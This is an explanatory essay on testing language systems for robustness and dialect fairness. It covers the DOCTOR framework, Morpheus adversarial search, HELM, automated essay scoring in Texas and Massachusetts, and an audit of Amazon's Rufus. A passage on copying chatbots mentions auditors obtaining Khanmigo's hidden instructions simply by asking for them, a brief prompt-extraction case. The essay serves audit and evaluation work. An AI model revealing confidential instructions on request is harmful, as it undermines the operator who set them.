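Some of the altered questions may have been unfair tests of the model. Tan and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 130 altered questions that had badly lowered the score. The workers thought a person could have written 94 percent of them, and that 93 percent were at least somewhat likely to have kept their meaning. When native speakers of American English judged them, the figures fell to 86 and 84 percent. If the native speakers were right, up to a sixth of these failures might not be real.

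A score of 69.47 also does not predict what a learner of English would experience, because Morpheus picks word forms that lower a particular model's performance rather than those learners tend to use. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some of its sentences are unrealistic.

In the paper, the score of a version of BERT trained only on answerable questions fell from 93.14 to 82.79 under Morpheus. The score of a version also trained to recognise unanswerable questions fell much further, from 81.19 to 57.47. This second model seems to have treated unusual grammar as a sign that a question had no answer. Declining to answer is usually safer than guessing, but here it would leave people who write nonstandard English with fewer answers than everyone else.

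Translation models did even worse. On a standard set of English news sentences, one model's score for French translations fell from 43.16 to 20.57. In a sentence about Israeli warplanes and Fox News, Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox" to "Foxes", and the model produced a French sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The paper also supports running a new search on each system. Questions that Morpheus had altered to cause errors in an older model, BiDAF, lowered SpanBERT's score only to 81.95, while questions altered to cause errors in SpanBERT itself lowered it to 69.47. Reusing the BiDAF questions as a fixed test set would have overstated SpanBERT's performance by about 12 points.

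Such a search is harder for outsiders. Morpheus normally uses the probabilities a model assigns to its answers as a graded measure of whether a change is bringing the model closer to failure. Scores for the final answer work less well in question answering, because they tend to stay at the maximum and then drop suddenly. A regulator who can see only a chatbot's text may therefore run a weaker search and overestimate the chatbot's reliability. In the DOCTOR paper, Tan and colleagues suggest that the industry could agree on a standard set of internal data that systems should release to testers.

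### Who runs the tests, and what happens after launch

Tan and colleagues propose three separate sets of tests. The development team runs its own set regularly while building the system. Engineers can compare the variants that fail with those that don't to work out what the model gets wrong and whether a change to the training data helps.

At the company level, a red team that looks for flaws in the company's own products maintains tests that apply to all of them. The team runs these tests during regular audits, after incidents and before major releases, and may also test live products at random. Regulators or other independent bodies use a third set of tests to certify products. The paper compares these to the minimum safety standards for household appliances, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. A company might set a higher standard than the regulator's to protect its reputation.

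Tan and colleagues want regulators to hide their tests from developers, and results from Morpheus provide some evidence for this. The 2020 team trained SpanBERT for one more round on questions with varied inflections, which raised its score on the original set of altered questions from 69.47 to 85.17. When Morpheus searched again for weaknesses in the retrained model, the score was 82.76. The training clearly worked, but a regulator who reused the old questions would have overstated the model's score by more than two points.

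Once a system passes, its developer publishes the average-case and worst-case scores for each dimension on the system's model card, a document that describes a model's training, intended use and limitations. If the developer also keeps the altered inputs and the desired outputs, an auditor can check whether the altered inputs kept their original meaning, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

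After launch, the operator of a large system can convene community juries, in which people affected by the system, or their advocates, describe what has gone wrong. A smaller team can put a complaints form online. The experts and advocates use this information to add dimensions or change thresholds. If complaints showed that many customers dictate their messages, for example, the company might add a test that swaps words that sound alike. The paper does not say how often this should happen or who can force a company to act on a jury's complaints.

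### HELM's robustness and fairness scores

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark known as HELM, applied worst-case scoring to many tasks. It uses the same formula as DOCTOR but always counts the original input as one of the variants, so a model's robustness score can never exceed its accuracy.

HELM's perturbations are natural and fairly mild, such as changes in capitalisation and common misspellings. The researchers ruled out adversarial search because it would have needed too many queries to each model. A HELM robustness score is therefore the worst result from a fixed list, and a search like Morpheus would probably find worse results. The fixed list does make scores comparable across models.

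*Dynaboard* (2021) instead measures robustness as the percentage of predictions that stay the same after a perturbation. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every spelling of a question gets full marks for that question under Dynaboard and zero under HELM.

HELM uses the same worst-case formula for fairness. The perturbations rewrite Standard American English as African American English, or change words that indicate a person's race or gender. The resulting score mixes fairness with accuracy. Suppose one model answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly in both dialects. Another answers 90 correctly in Standard American English but only 60 of those in African American English. Both have a worst-case score of 60 percent, although only the second model does worse in African American English.

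HELM also reports accuracy on the perturbed text for each group, which would reveal the difference. DOCTOR's relative difference would also distinguish the two models, because it is zero for the first and 20 percent for the second, which has an average of 75 and a worst case of 60.

The HELM researchers also point out that rewritten text starts from one group's writing, so it misses other ways in which groups differ, such as the subjects they write about. Where a dataset records who wrote a text or whom it describes, HELM therefore also compares accuracy on the original texts from each group. Most of its datasets don't record this.

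### A detector for violent posts

Tan and colleagues apply the first step of their framework to two imaginary systems. One marks essays in Singapore, and the other detects violent content in English-language social media posts in the United States. The second system either removes posts itself or alerts human moderators, who can call the police. A compliance officer at the company has to make sure that this system does not discriminate.

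The people most at risk from violent posts include women, immigrants, ethnic minorities and LGBTQ people. Some of them are also at risk from the detector, because earlier research found that toxicity classifiers flag posts in African American English more often. Someone may get hurt if the system misses a real threat, and the police may visit an innocent person if it mistakes a harmless post for one.

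The detector has to recognise violent content and distinguish people who intend to use lethal violence from those who only talk about it. The paper takes its names for these groups, "Hunters" and "Howlers", from a 2019 doctoral thesis.

For the first task, the paper lists dimensions that should not affect the output, including spelling, grammar, word choice, idioms, mixing languages, and references to sensitive attributes. A tester could turn each into an invariance test. For instance, if the detector ignores a post in standard spelling, it should not flag the same post as a threat when the author writes "startin" instead of "starting".

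The second task also needs tests in which the detector's output should change. The detector should respond to first-person pronouns and adverbs of certainty, because "I will definitely do it" suggests more intent than "maybe someone will do it". But the paper also requires the detector to be unaffected by the dimensions listed for the first task, including word choice. A tester would have to exclude words that express certainty from the word-choice variants, or the two requirements would contradict each other.

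Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case because the desired output depends on who is speaking, even if every word is the same. The detector should flag a post when an outsider uses the slur, but not when members of the group use it among themselves.

Algorithm 1 assigns one desired output to each example, so the tester would need two tests. The first would present the posts as written by group members, with no flag as the desired output, and the second would present them as written by outsiders, with a flag as the desired output. A detector that takes only the text of a post as input can't pass both, because it receives the same input in each test and, unless its output varies at random, gives the same answer. Retraining it on text alone wouldn't fix this.

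To meet the requirement, the detector needs information about the speaker, perhaps from a profile, earlier posts or the replies. The company would then have to collect or guess users' race or sexual orientation, and every wrong guess could produce a wrong flag. It could instead send all posts with slurs to human moderators, who would face some of the same uncertainty. Tan and colleagues state the requirement but do not discuss how a system could determine who is speaking.

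They also call for the right balance between missed threats and false alarms but don't propose one. A single worst-case score can't show this balance, so the panel would need separate thresholds for violent and harmless posts. The threshold for harmless posts would have to be very strict. If 100 posts in a million contain real threats and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

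### What the paper leaves open

The DOCTOR paper contains no experiment. Tan and colleagues did not take a system through the six steps, so they have no evidence that a team using the framework would find more faults, or more serious ones, than a team without it. The CheckList paper does include a small trial of this kind. Morpheus shows that one worst-case test can work on research models, but it does not test the panels, the thresholds or the community juries.

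The framework's largest gap is how to set the thresholds. The paper leaves them to ethicists, in consultation with other experts and stakeholders, and gives neither a number nor a method for settling disagreements. It describes the choice of which dimensions to prioritise as a matter of values and power. That seems right, but it means two panels could examine the same system, follow all six steps and reach opposite verdicts. Both would at least have to state their thresholds openly, where others could criticise them.

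Tan and colleagues also admit that synthetic text may not match real language. For example, a program that imitates African American English may produce sentences that speakers of the dialect would not write. They accept this limitation partly because real data is expensive. One dataset of 96,000 questions and answers cost $60,000, and a tester would need a new dataset for each dimension. Testing one dimension at a time can also miss failures, because real messages can combine dialect, typos and slang, and a system that handles each one separately may fail when they occur together.

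Finally, the paper excludes raw language models. This mattered little in 2021, because developers usually trained a language model further for one task, such as sorting messages, and the tester could examine the result. People now use general-purpose chatbots for all kinds of tasks without further training. HELM offered one way to test such models in 2022. It put five worked examples of a task in the prompt and scored the model's responses, which gave each task its own measure of performance.

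*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on questions from well-known benchmarks, altered with typos, extra spaces, added phrases and paraphrases. A language model and three human annotators checked samples of the altered questions and judged that 99.8 percent had kept all the crucial information.

On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word- or character-level change lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Across all the models, a single type of change altered their ranking in 63 percent of cases.

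Romanou and colleagues measured these drops using the worst type of change for a whole benchmark, whereas DOCTOR's worst-case score uses the worst variant of each question. In the customer-message example, the most damaging misspellings were swapped letters and dropped vowels, and the program still sorted three of five messages correctly with either, a score of 60 percent. The score is 40 percent when each message has its own worst variant. Using each question's worst variant can never give a higher score, so Claude's and GPT-5's worst-case losses may be larger than the published ones.

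Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from wording and how much from differences in question difficulty. If p is the overall proportion of correct answers, the total variance is p(1 − p). The part due to wording is the average of that quantity calculated for each question. For the customer messages, the total is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and the part due to wording is 0.1125, or 60 percent. In the experiments, wording accounted for up to half of the variance for a given model. The true share may be lower, because the researchers ran each variant only once and could not separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation.

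Testers of a general-purpose model still have to choose a task first, and that is harder than it was in 2021. A panel for an essay-marking program knows what the program is for and roughly who will use it, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't list all its uses, so no panel could set thresholds for every one. Tan and colleagues expected regulators to certify complete systems, such as one that answers customers' enquiries, rather than the language models inside them. GPT-5's results on multiple-choice questions would not be enough to certify such a system.

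## Automated essay scoring in public examinations

A program that marks essays has a specific task and known users, so a panel can write requirements for it. Tan and colleagues drafted requirements for an imagined case in which Singapore's education ministry sets one standard for every program that scores students' short answers and essays. Texas and Massachusetts, which already use such programs in statewide exams, instead rely mainly on checking whether the programs give the same scores as human markers.

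### Requirements for a Singapore standard

Schools in Singapore teach most subjects in English, but many students speak another language at home. Some speak a colloquial variety of English, and fluency in the prestige variety is associated with higher socioeconomic status. A program that took marks off for colloquial grammar in a history exam would penalise poorer students for something unrelated to history. One that took marks off for every unusual spelling would similarly penalise dyslexic students. A low score can keep a student out of the degree course they wanted.

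Tan and colleagues therefore treat exams that test content separately from exams that test language. In a history exam, the mark should stay the same if the student writes a longer answer, uses simpler words, makes grammatical errors, follows the sentence structure of their first language or misspells a word that isn't a key term. Signs of the student's gender or ethnicity shouldn't affect the mark either, but the scoring program should detect answers written to trick it. In a grammar exam, spelling should make no difference, but grammatical errors should lower the mark if they are errors in the variety of English the student is expected to use.

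To draft these rules, the ministry would consult teachers of each subject, linguists, computer scientists, and students, through unions or focus groups.

Real marking schemes do not always score skills independently. Texas gives essays up to six points for ideas and up to four for conventions, such as grammar and spelling, but an essay that gets zero for ideas automatically gets zero for conventions. Human markers follow the same rule, so comparing a program's scores with theirs would never reveal a problem with the rule.

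Texas has applied something like the Singapore spelling rule to very short answers, where students type a word, number or phrase. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes a review in which subject experts gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, 1.7 percent of the exams they checked. The state gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". This is more lenient than the Singapore rule, which excludes key terms. The state's essay-scoring program had not marked these answers. The experts made the corrections after the state had published its school ratings, but testing the scoring with misspelled correct answers could have exposed the problem before the exam.

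### How Texas tests its scoring program

In December 2023, the Texas Education Agency began using a program to score longer written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The program, built by Cambium Assessment, measures features of an answer's meaning and writing, including spelling, grammar and paragraphing. It learns from thousands of human-scored answers to predict the score a person would give. State officials say it differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT. They estimate that scoring every answer by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

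The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* evaluates the scoring program on reading and language arts exams, using 9.7 million answers to 24 questions. The program supplied 71.8 percent of the final scores and people supplied the rest. The evaluation uses three measures. Exact agreement is the percentage of answers to which the program and the human marker gave the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart the scores are, and the standardized mean difference shows whether one marker gives higher scores on average.

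Suppose a person and two programs each score five essays from 0 to 4.

| Essay | Person | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Exact agreement | | 60% | 80% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Standardized mean difference | | 0 | 0.55 |

To calculate kappa, the tester squares the gap between the human score and the program's score for each essay and takes the average, which is 0.4 for program A. The tester then pairs every human score with every score from program A, as if the program's scores were assigned at random. The average squared gap is now 2.8, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.8, or 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Program B matches the human score more often, but its one large error reduces its kappa to 1 − 3.2/4.0, or 0.20.

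The standardized mean difference is the person's average score minus the program's, divided by their pooled standard deviation. For program B this is (2 − 1.2)/1.45, or 0.55. For program A it is zero, the ideal value, although the program gave the weakest essay a point too many and the strongest a point too few.

For short answers, Texas requires the program to meet three criteria on each question:

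- Its exact agreement with the final human score is no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people.
- Its kappa is no more than 0.10 below the kappa for two people.
- The standardized mean difference is between −0.15 and 0.15.

An essay's final score is normally the sum of two people's marks, so there is no second human total to compare it with. The program must instead reach a kappa of at least 0.70 and stay within the same limits on the mean difference.

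Unlike the DOCTOR paper, Texas gives actual thresholds, but two of them are easier to meet when human markers disagree more often. On one fourth-grade reading question, two human markers agreed on only 67.9 percent of answers, so the program could have passed with about 63 percent, though it reached 72.4 percent.

All 24 questions passed a check on a random sample of about 10 percent of answers, which people marked without seeing the program's scores. On short answers, the program matched the final human score 87.1 percent of the time on average, while two people matched each other 84.8 percent of the time. On essays, its kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.92.

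Even when kappa is high, many students can get a different score from the one a person would have given. On tenth-grade essays, the kappa for ideas was 0.87, but the program and the human markers gave the same score to only 49.8 percent of essays. They differed by at least two points out of six on 12.2 percent. Texas sets no minimum for exact agreement on essay totals. Human markers are not very consistent either. When two markers scored ideas from 0 to 3, they gave the same score to between 60 and 69 percent of essays, depending on the grade level.

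Cambium had also used part of the random sample to retrain the program around the time of the exam. On answers held out from this retraining, one tenth-grade question failed, with exact agreement of 77.0 percent, compared with 84.1 percent between two people. On the full random sample, including the answers used for retraining, agreement was 79.5 percent and the question passed. Even the held-out result may overstate the program's performance, because two people had agreed on the scores for most of the answers supplied for retraining.

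The agency repeated the tests for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. The same tenth-grade question failed for boys and emergent bilingual students, because the program agreed with a person less often than two people agreed with each other, by 5.5 and 5.8 points. These failures are weak evidence of unfairness because they were narrow and the gap for White students was 4.6 points. The program scored conventions in the ninth-grade essay more harshly than people did, by a standardized mean difference of 0.13 for White students and 0.04 for emergent bilingual students.

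The agency concluded that the scoring was "accurate, reliable, and fair". It did not include dyslexic students or speakers of particular dialects among its groups. It also did not test whether changing only the grammar or spelling of a reading-comprehension answer affected its score, so the results don't show whether the program would meet the Singapore requirements.

### Automatic zeros and human review

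Fixed rules gave about 10 percent of the essays a zero without any person reading them. The most common reasons were that the essay had fewer than nine words (4.7 percent) and that at least 80 percent of it matched the reading passage or instructions (3.9 percent). Other rules covered blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know" and answers written mainly in Spanish. In third grade, about 16 percent of essays got an automatic zero.

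Many of these essays probably deserved zero, but the agency excluded them when it calculated agreement. The results therefore don't show how often a person would have given these essays points, for example when a child quoted heavily from the passage.

Other answers could go to a person because of random selection, an unusual feature or low confidence. Confidence is a statistical estimate of how likely the program's score is to match a human score. People scored the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence, and their scores replaced the program's. Both the original and the retrained versions of the program flagged answers, so about 16 percent of all answers went to people because of low confidence.

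The low-confidence flag picked out answers on which the program agreed with people less often. For short answers, exact agreement was 72.5 percent in the flagged group, compared with 87.1 percent in the random sample. For conventions in tenth-grade essays, it was 27.4 percent, compared with 58.8 percent.

People also found the low-confidence essays hard to mark. For tenth-grade conventions, agreement between two human markers fell from a kappa of 0.69 in the random sample to 0.32 in the low-confidence group. Human review removes the program's error, but another marker might well have given the essay a different score.

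The program also flags answers made up largely of words that did not appear in its training examples, so it probably catches severe misspelling as well as random typing. Human scorers gave 97 to 100 percent of these answers a zero, and the agency suggested that it might stop sending them for human review. But of the 1,868 third-grade essays flagged this way, about 3 percent earned points for ideas. If the agency had given all 1,868 a zero, roughly 50 children would have lost those points. Overall agreement would hardly have changed, and the loss would probably have fallen mostly on the weakest spellers.

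### The Massachusetts error

Massachusetts also uses a program to score essays in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes the process. The state trains the program on thousands of essays that people have scored and tests it on others. In grades 3 to 8, the program gives the first score and people check 10 percent of essays. In grade 10, a program and a person both score every essay.

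In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

The district alerted the state, whose testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. The state education department confirmed to Boston.com that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19 percent, had received wrong scores (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*). The department said an average of one or two students per district were affected, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts would be nearly ten per district. It blamed a temporary "technical issue" that it had resolved by early August, and did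 not explain what had gone wrong.

Agreement figures from before the exam could not have revealed a fault that appeared only during live scoring. The program might have matched human markers well on every test essay and still given wrong scores later, for example because the software that passed essays to it failed.

Even if the fault had been present during testing, it would have had little effect on the averages. Suppose all 1,400 essays were wrong by six points, like the one in Lowell. These errors would add about 0.07 to the average squared gap between human and program scores across 750,000 essays. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of two points, pairing them at random would give an average squared gap of about 8, so kappa would fall by less than 0.01.

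The 10 percent human check had a better chance of catching the fault. If the fault was spread evenly across grades 3 to 8, people would have reread about 140 of the affected essays. A reviewer might have noticed a pattern by examining every large disagreement, but probably not by watching only the average. The state also sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final, which gave the Lowell teacher a chance to catch the fault.

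### Rescoring requests in Texas

In Texas, districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore an answer. A request costs $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 2,758 requests for reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21 percent of those requested.

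Dallas has been one of the most active districts in requesting rescores. In 2024, it asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43 percent gained points, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Scores rose on 35 percent of the 5,420 tests it submitted in 2025 and on 34 percent of the more than 5,100 it submitted in 2026.

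These percentages do not measure the program's error rate, because districts choose the tests they think are most likely to gain points, and under the state's policy a review cannot lower a score. Many scores would rise even if the essays were chosen at random. In the 2024 evaluation, the program and human markers gave different scores for ideas to about 46 percent of essays. Their averages were nearly equal, so the human score would have been higher in roughly half of those cases. A new human reading might therefore raise the ideas score of about a fifth of essays, even if the program did not tend to mark too low.

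People had given 42 percent of the scores that reviews raised in 2026, and the program had given 58 percent. If the program still supplied around 72 percent of all scores, as in 2024, human scores were more likely to be raised than the program's. People receive the answers that are hardest for the program to score, so this difference doesn't show that they are worse markers.

In 2025, scores rose on 85 percent of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring, nearly 40 percent of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70 percent of submitted third-grade tests also gained points. Even allowing for careful selection by districts, increases this large are hard to explain as ordinary disagreement and suggest a problem with the scoring of that grade's written answers. Sorting complaints by grade and question can reveal a fault that would not show up in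 a statewide percentage.

Complaints can also point to the wrong cause. After the program's first year, WFAA, a Dallas television station, reported that the share of the city's fifth graders who got zero on the essay had risen from 25 to 49 percent. The superintendent asked whether the program was responsible. But in the state's random sample of fifth-grade essays, human markers gave 47 percent a zero for ideas, while the program gave 38 percent a zero. The sample excluded the automatic zeros, about 7 percent of essays in that grade, and was not limited to Dallas. Still, the comparison suggests that human markers would have given at least as many zeros to the essays the program scored.

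A wrong score matters most near the pass mark. Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas submitted 59 tests for rescoring in 2025, and seven students moved from failing to passing English. Some could skip a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team. Scores also affect schools. Texas uses them to rate schools from A to F, and it can replace a district's elected board after years of failing grades at one of its schools.

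Since December 2025, Texas has had people rescore reading and language arts essays, even without a complaint, when the student was one point below the next performance level. House Bill 8 does not require this until the 2027–28 school year, as the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains. In San Antonio's Northside district, this rescoring covered 23 percent of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

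This policy directs human effort to the scores where one point matters most, but it only catches scores that are too low. A student who passed by one point because the program scored the essay too high does not get a second reading. If reviews can only raise scores, they will also increase the number of passes when markers merely disagree.

Rescoring requests depend on who knows about the process and can afford the risk. More than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks submitted tests in 2026. The principal of Thomas Jefferson, where most students come from low-income families, thought parents there were unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore. If schools with less money or staff time send fewer requests, errors affecting their students will be less visible in the complaint data. The state could avoid this by also rescoring a random sample of final program scores from every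 district and publishing how many would go up and down.

### Human markers as the oracle

Several Texas districts sued over the scoring system in 2024 and lost. In his July 2025 opinion, Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the program and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. The state's agreement figures have the same limitation. They are good evidence about whether replacing human scorers with a program would change the scores, but much weaker evidence that the scores are fair.

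If human markers took one point off history answers written in colloquial English, a program trained on their scores would learn to do the same. It could agree with the markers on every answer and have a standardized mean difference of zero for every group, yet break the Singapore rule each time it deducted the point.

A fairer program could fail the Texas test. If it ignored colloquial grammar, it would give those students one point more than the human markers did. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standardized mean difference for that group would be about −0.67, well outside the limit of −0.15. The developer might then retrain the program to copy the human markers' bias.

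Comparing groups is more useful when people and programs have different biases. Tan and colleagues cite research by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) and by Ramineni and Williamson (2018) on the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. Programs scored the argument essays of some groups, including African American men, lower than human markers did. A gap like this is worth investigating, but it could come from harsh scoring by the program, lenient scoring by people, or both.

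An invariance test can detect a bias that people and programs share. An exam board could rewrite a history answer in colloquial grammar, without changing the facts or argument, and see whether the program's score changes.

The board could also give the two versions to separate groups of human markers. If the colloquial version received lower scores on average, the board would know that its training data contained the bias and could retrain the markers before collecting more scores. But an invariance test can't replace comparison with human scores, because a program that gave every answer three points would pass.

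## An audit of Amazon's Rufus chatbot across English dialects

An outsider can also run an invariance test on a commercial product. Harvey and colleagues ran one on Rufus through the Amazon phone app, with the same access as any shopper. Their method has five steps: identify a target, collect prompts, perturb them, collect the responses and evaluate them.

The audit measured fairness by testing for quality-of-service harms. Earlier dialect studies had mostly looked for representational harms, such as stereotypes and demeaning remarks. Developers now train chatbots to avoid insulting people, so a chatbot may pass a test for representational harms and still be less useful to some users. Filtering harmful text out of the training data can even make this worse, because the filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities, which leaves a model with fewer examples of how they write.

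### The target and the questions

Rufus was available to tens of millions of people in the United States, so its users probably wrote in many dialects. Because it ran on Amazon's own model, earlier tests of models such as GPT-4 provided little evidence about Rufus.

The auditors took 30 questions from two Amazon announcements. Amazon had suggested some of them to shoppers and said that people had been asking the others. They included "What do I need to make a souffle?", "Compare OLED and QLED TVs" and "Where is my order?" Six concerned a particular item, such as a cordless drill or a mascara. For these, the auditors picked a product at random from the first page of search results and asked the question on its product page.

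A company's own sample questions are probably easier than the ones shoppers usually ask. Failures on them are therefore stronger evidence of a problem, but the error rates don't describe everyday use. Harvey and colleagues would have preferred to collect questions from real users, which costs more and takes longer.

### How rules produce a dialect

The auditors translated the questions with Multi-VALUE, a program that Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) describe. Its rules come from an atlas in which linguists record the grammatical features of English dialects and how common each feature is. The program covers 189 of the atlas's 235 features.

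The program labels each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence, then applies the rules that fit. Singaporean English, for instance, has a passive that uses "give". To convert "The phone was dropped by my son", the program would take the subject ("the phone"), add "give" and whoever did it ("my son"), and end with the plain form of the verb, producing "The phone give my son drop".

The program always applies a feature that the atlas lists as obligatory in a dialect. It has a 60 percent chance of applying a feature that is neither pervasive nor rare, and a 30 percent chance of applying a rare one, so two translations of the same sentence can differ.

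Harvey and colleagues translated the questions into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English and kept the Standard American English originals. They then made every version less formal in three steps, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typos. Thirty questions in six varieties at four levels of formality make 720 prompts. The table shows this for the jacket question, with a made-up typo in the last row.

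| Level of writing | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| As translated | Is this jacket machine washable? | This here jacket machine washable? |
| Lower case | is this jacket machine washable? | this here jacket machine washable? |
| No punctuation | is this jacket machine washable | this here jacket machine washable |
| With typos | is this jakcet machine washable | this here jakcet machine washable |

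In lower case, the standard version got the care instructions and the African American English version got links to other jackets.

### What Rufus got wrong

The auditors opened a new Amazon account, typed in the prompts by hand and cleared the chat history after each one. They marked each reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked some information, and as incorrect if the reply was factually wrong. For questions about past orders, they counted a link to the shopper's order page as correct.

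A request to rephrase is a less serious fault than a false answer. But if speakers of one dialect have to rephrase more often than everyone else, they do more work to get the same help.

Harvey and colleagues used paired t-tests to compare a dialect with standard English. Each pair is the same question in the two varieties, scored +1 if only the dialect version failed, −1 if only the standard version failed, and 0 if the results matched. The test shows whether the average score is further from zero than chance would explain. The auditors also applied a standard correction for multiple tests, since some of the many comparisons would otherwise look significant by chance.

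Rufus's replies to Indian and Singaporean English were unsure significantly more often than its replies to standard English. Its replies to African American, Indian and Singaporean English were incorrect significantly more often. All these differences had p-values below 0.01, so gaps this large would be rare if dialect made no difference. The auditors reported no significant increase for Appalachian or Chicano English.

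Error rates were highest for dialect prompts with typos. Among prompts with typos, Singaporean English was the only dialect for which the auditors reported significantly more incorrect replies than for standard English (p < 0.05). With 30 such prompts per variety, the test could easily have missed real differences for the other dialects.

Harvey and colleagues conclude that typos make the dialect problem worse. A further test, an analysis of variance, found significant differences across combinations of dialect and writing level. But those differences could appear if typos and dialect each added their own errors, without the gap between dialects growing. Showing that typos widen the gap would require comparing its size with and without them.

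The p-values may also be too small. Each variety had 120 prompts, but these were four versions of 30 questions, and a chatbot that fails on one version of a question is more likely to fail on the others.

The same problem affects the audit's best-known result, the 69 percent failure rate on product questions without a verb. Six product questions in six varieties at four levels make 144 prompts, which matches the 36 without the verb plus the 108 with it, so the 36 seem to cover only six products. The comparison also doesn't isolate the missing verb, because the dialect versions could differ in other ways, as "this here jacket" does. The gap between 6 and 69 percent is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but a second test that dropped only the verb and covered many more products would have measured it better.

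Harvey and colleagues suggest that Amazon could have improved service dramatically by training Rufus to handle missing verbs. That training would probably have helped speakers of African American and Singaporean English most. It would not have fixed everything, because Rufus also did significantly worse on Indian English, and the atlas does not list missing verbs as common in that dialect.

### Testing a copy instead

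Typing 720 prompts into a phone is slow. An auditor can sometimes avoid this by giving a publicly available model the same written instructions as the chatbot and querying that copy with a program. To build the copy, the auditor needs to know which model the chatbot uses, what its instructions are, and what filters or tools surround it.

Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, was a good candidate for copying. Khan Academy had named the underlying model, and in October 2024 the auditors got what looked like the tutor's instructions by asking for them. Rufus was harder to copy accurately because Amazon kept both its model and its instructions private. The auditors tried anyway to see what would happen, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's. They could not confirm that the instructions were genuine.

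The researchers sent the copy of Rufus 1,620 prompts, more than twice as many as they had typed into the app. The copy had no product information, so they could mark its replies only as unsure or not. On identical prompts, replies from the copy and the real Rufus got the same mark more than 90 percent of the time.

That figure is less impressive if unsure replies were uncommon. If each system were unsure on a random 5 percent of prompts, the two would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90.5 percent, of prompts. A measure such as kappa, which Texas uses for its essay scores, would correct for this.

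The copy was also less confident when the prompt was in a dialect, which is better evidence that it resembled Rufus, though many language models may share that weakness. The copy could not have revealed the problem with the jacket, because it had no product page to answer from or catalogue to search. Harvey and colleagues recommend checking any copy against a small manual audit of the real system. They also think copies can be useful for diagnosis, since an auditor can change one component at a time and see how the results change.

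### The problem with paired tweets

The auditors wrote new prompts because they distrusted the text that earlier studies had used. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English along with standard English versions, and asked the models to judge the writers. In one experiment about a hypothetical murder case, the models sentenced the writer to death 27.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8 percent when it was in standard English, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*.

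Harvey and colleagues question the substantive validity of this comparison, meaning whether it measures what the researchers intended. The crowd workers who produced the standard versions were told to spell out acronyms, correct the punctuation and remove emoticons. For example, "I'm Makin $$$" became "I'm making money". The standard versions were therefore more formal, as well as in a different dialect.

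The workers were supposed to keep swear words, except for one racial slur, but often did not. In one tweet, the author swore at men and told them to "die real slow". The translation was that men "are not the best at having a high pain tolerance". When the auditors searched the collection for common swear words, the original contained more of them than its translation in over 10 percent of pairs. Language models tend to respond to toxic text with more toxic text, so a model might judge the author of the original more harshly even if dialect had no effect.

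This shows that dialect may not account for all of the earlier finding, not that the finding was wrong. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the tweets with other people's tweets in standard English, which would be about equally informal, but then the two sets would no longer say the same things.

Their other objection concerns ecological validity, which is how well a result carries over to the real situation. Hofmann and colleagues had language models sentence the writer of a tweet in a hypothetical trial, which is a reasonable way to study what the models associate with a dialect. But shoppers don't ask an assistant to do this, so the results are weak evidence of whether a shopper will get the washing instructions.

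### Rule-made dialect and real speakers

Multi-VALUE avoids the problem with the tweets by changing the grammar without changing the punctuation or tone, so the auditors could vary formality separately. But it may produce sentences that nobody would write.

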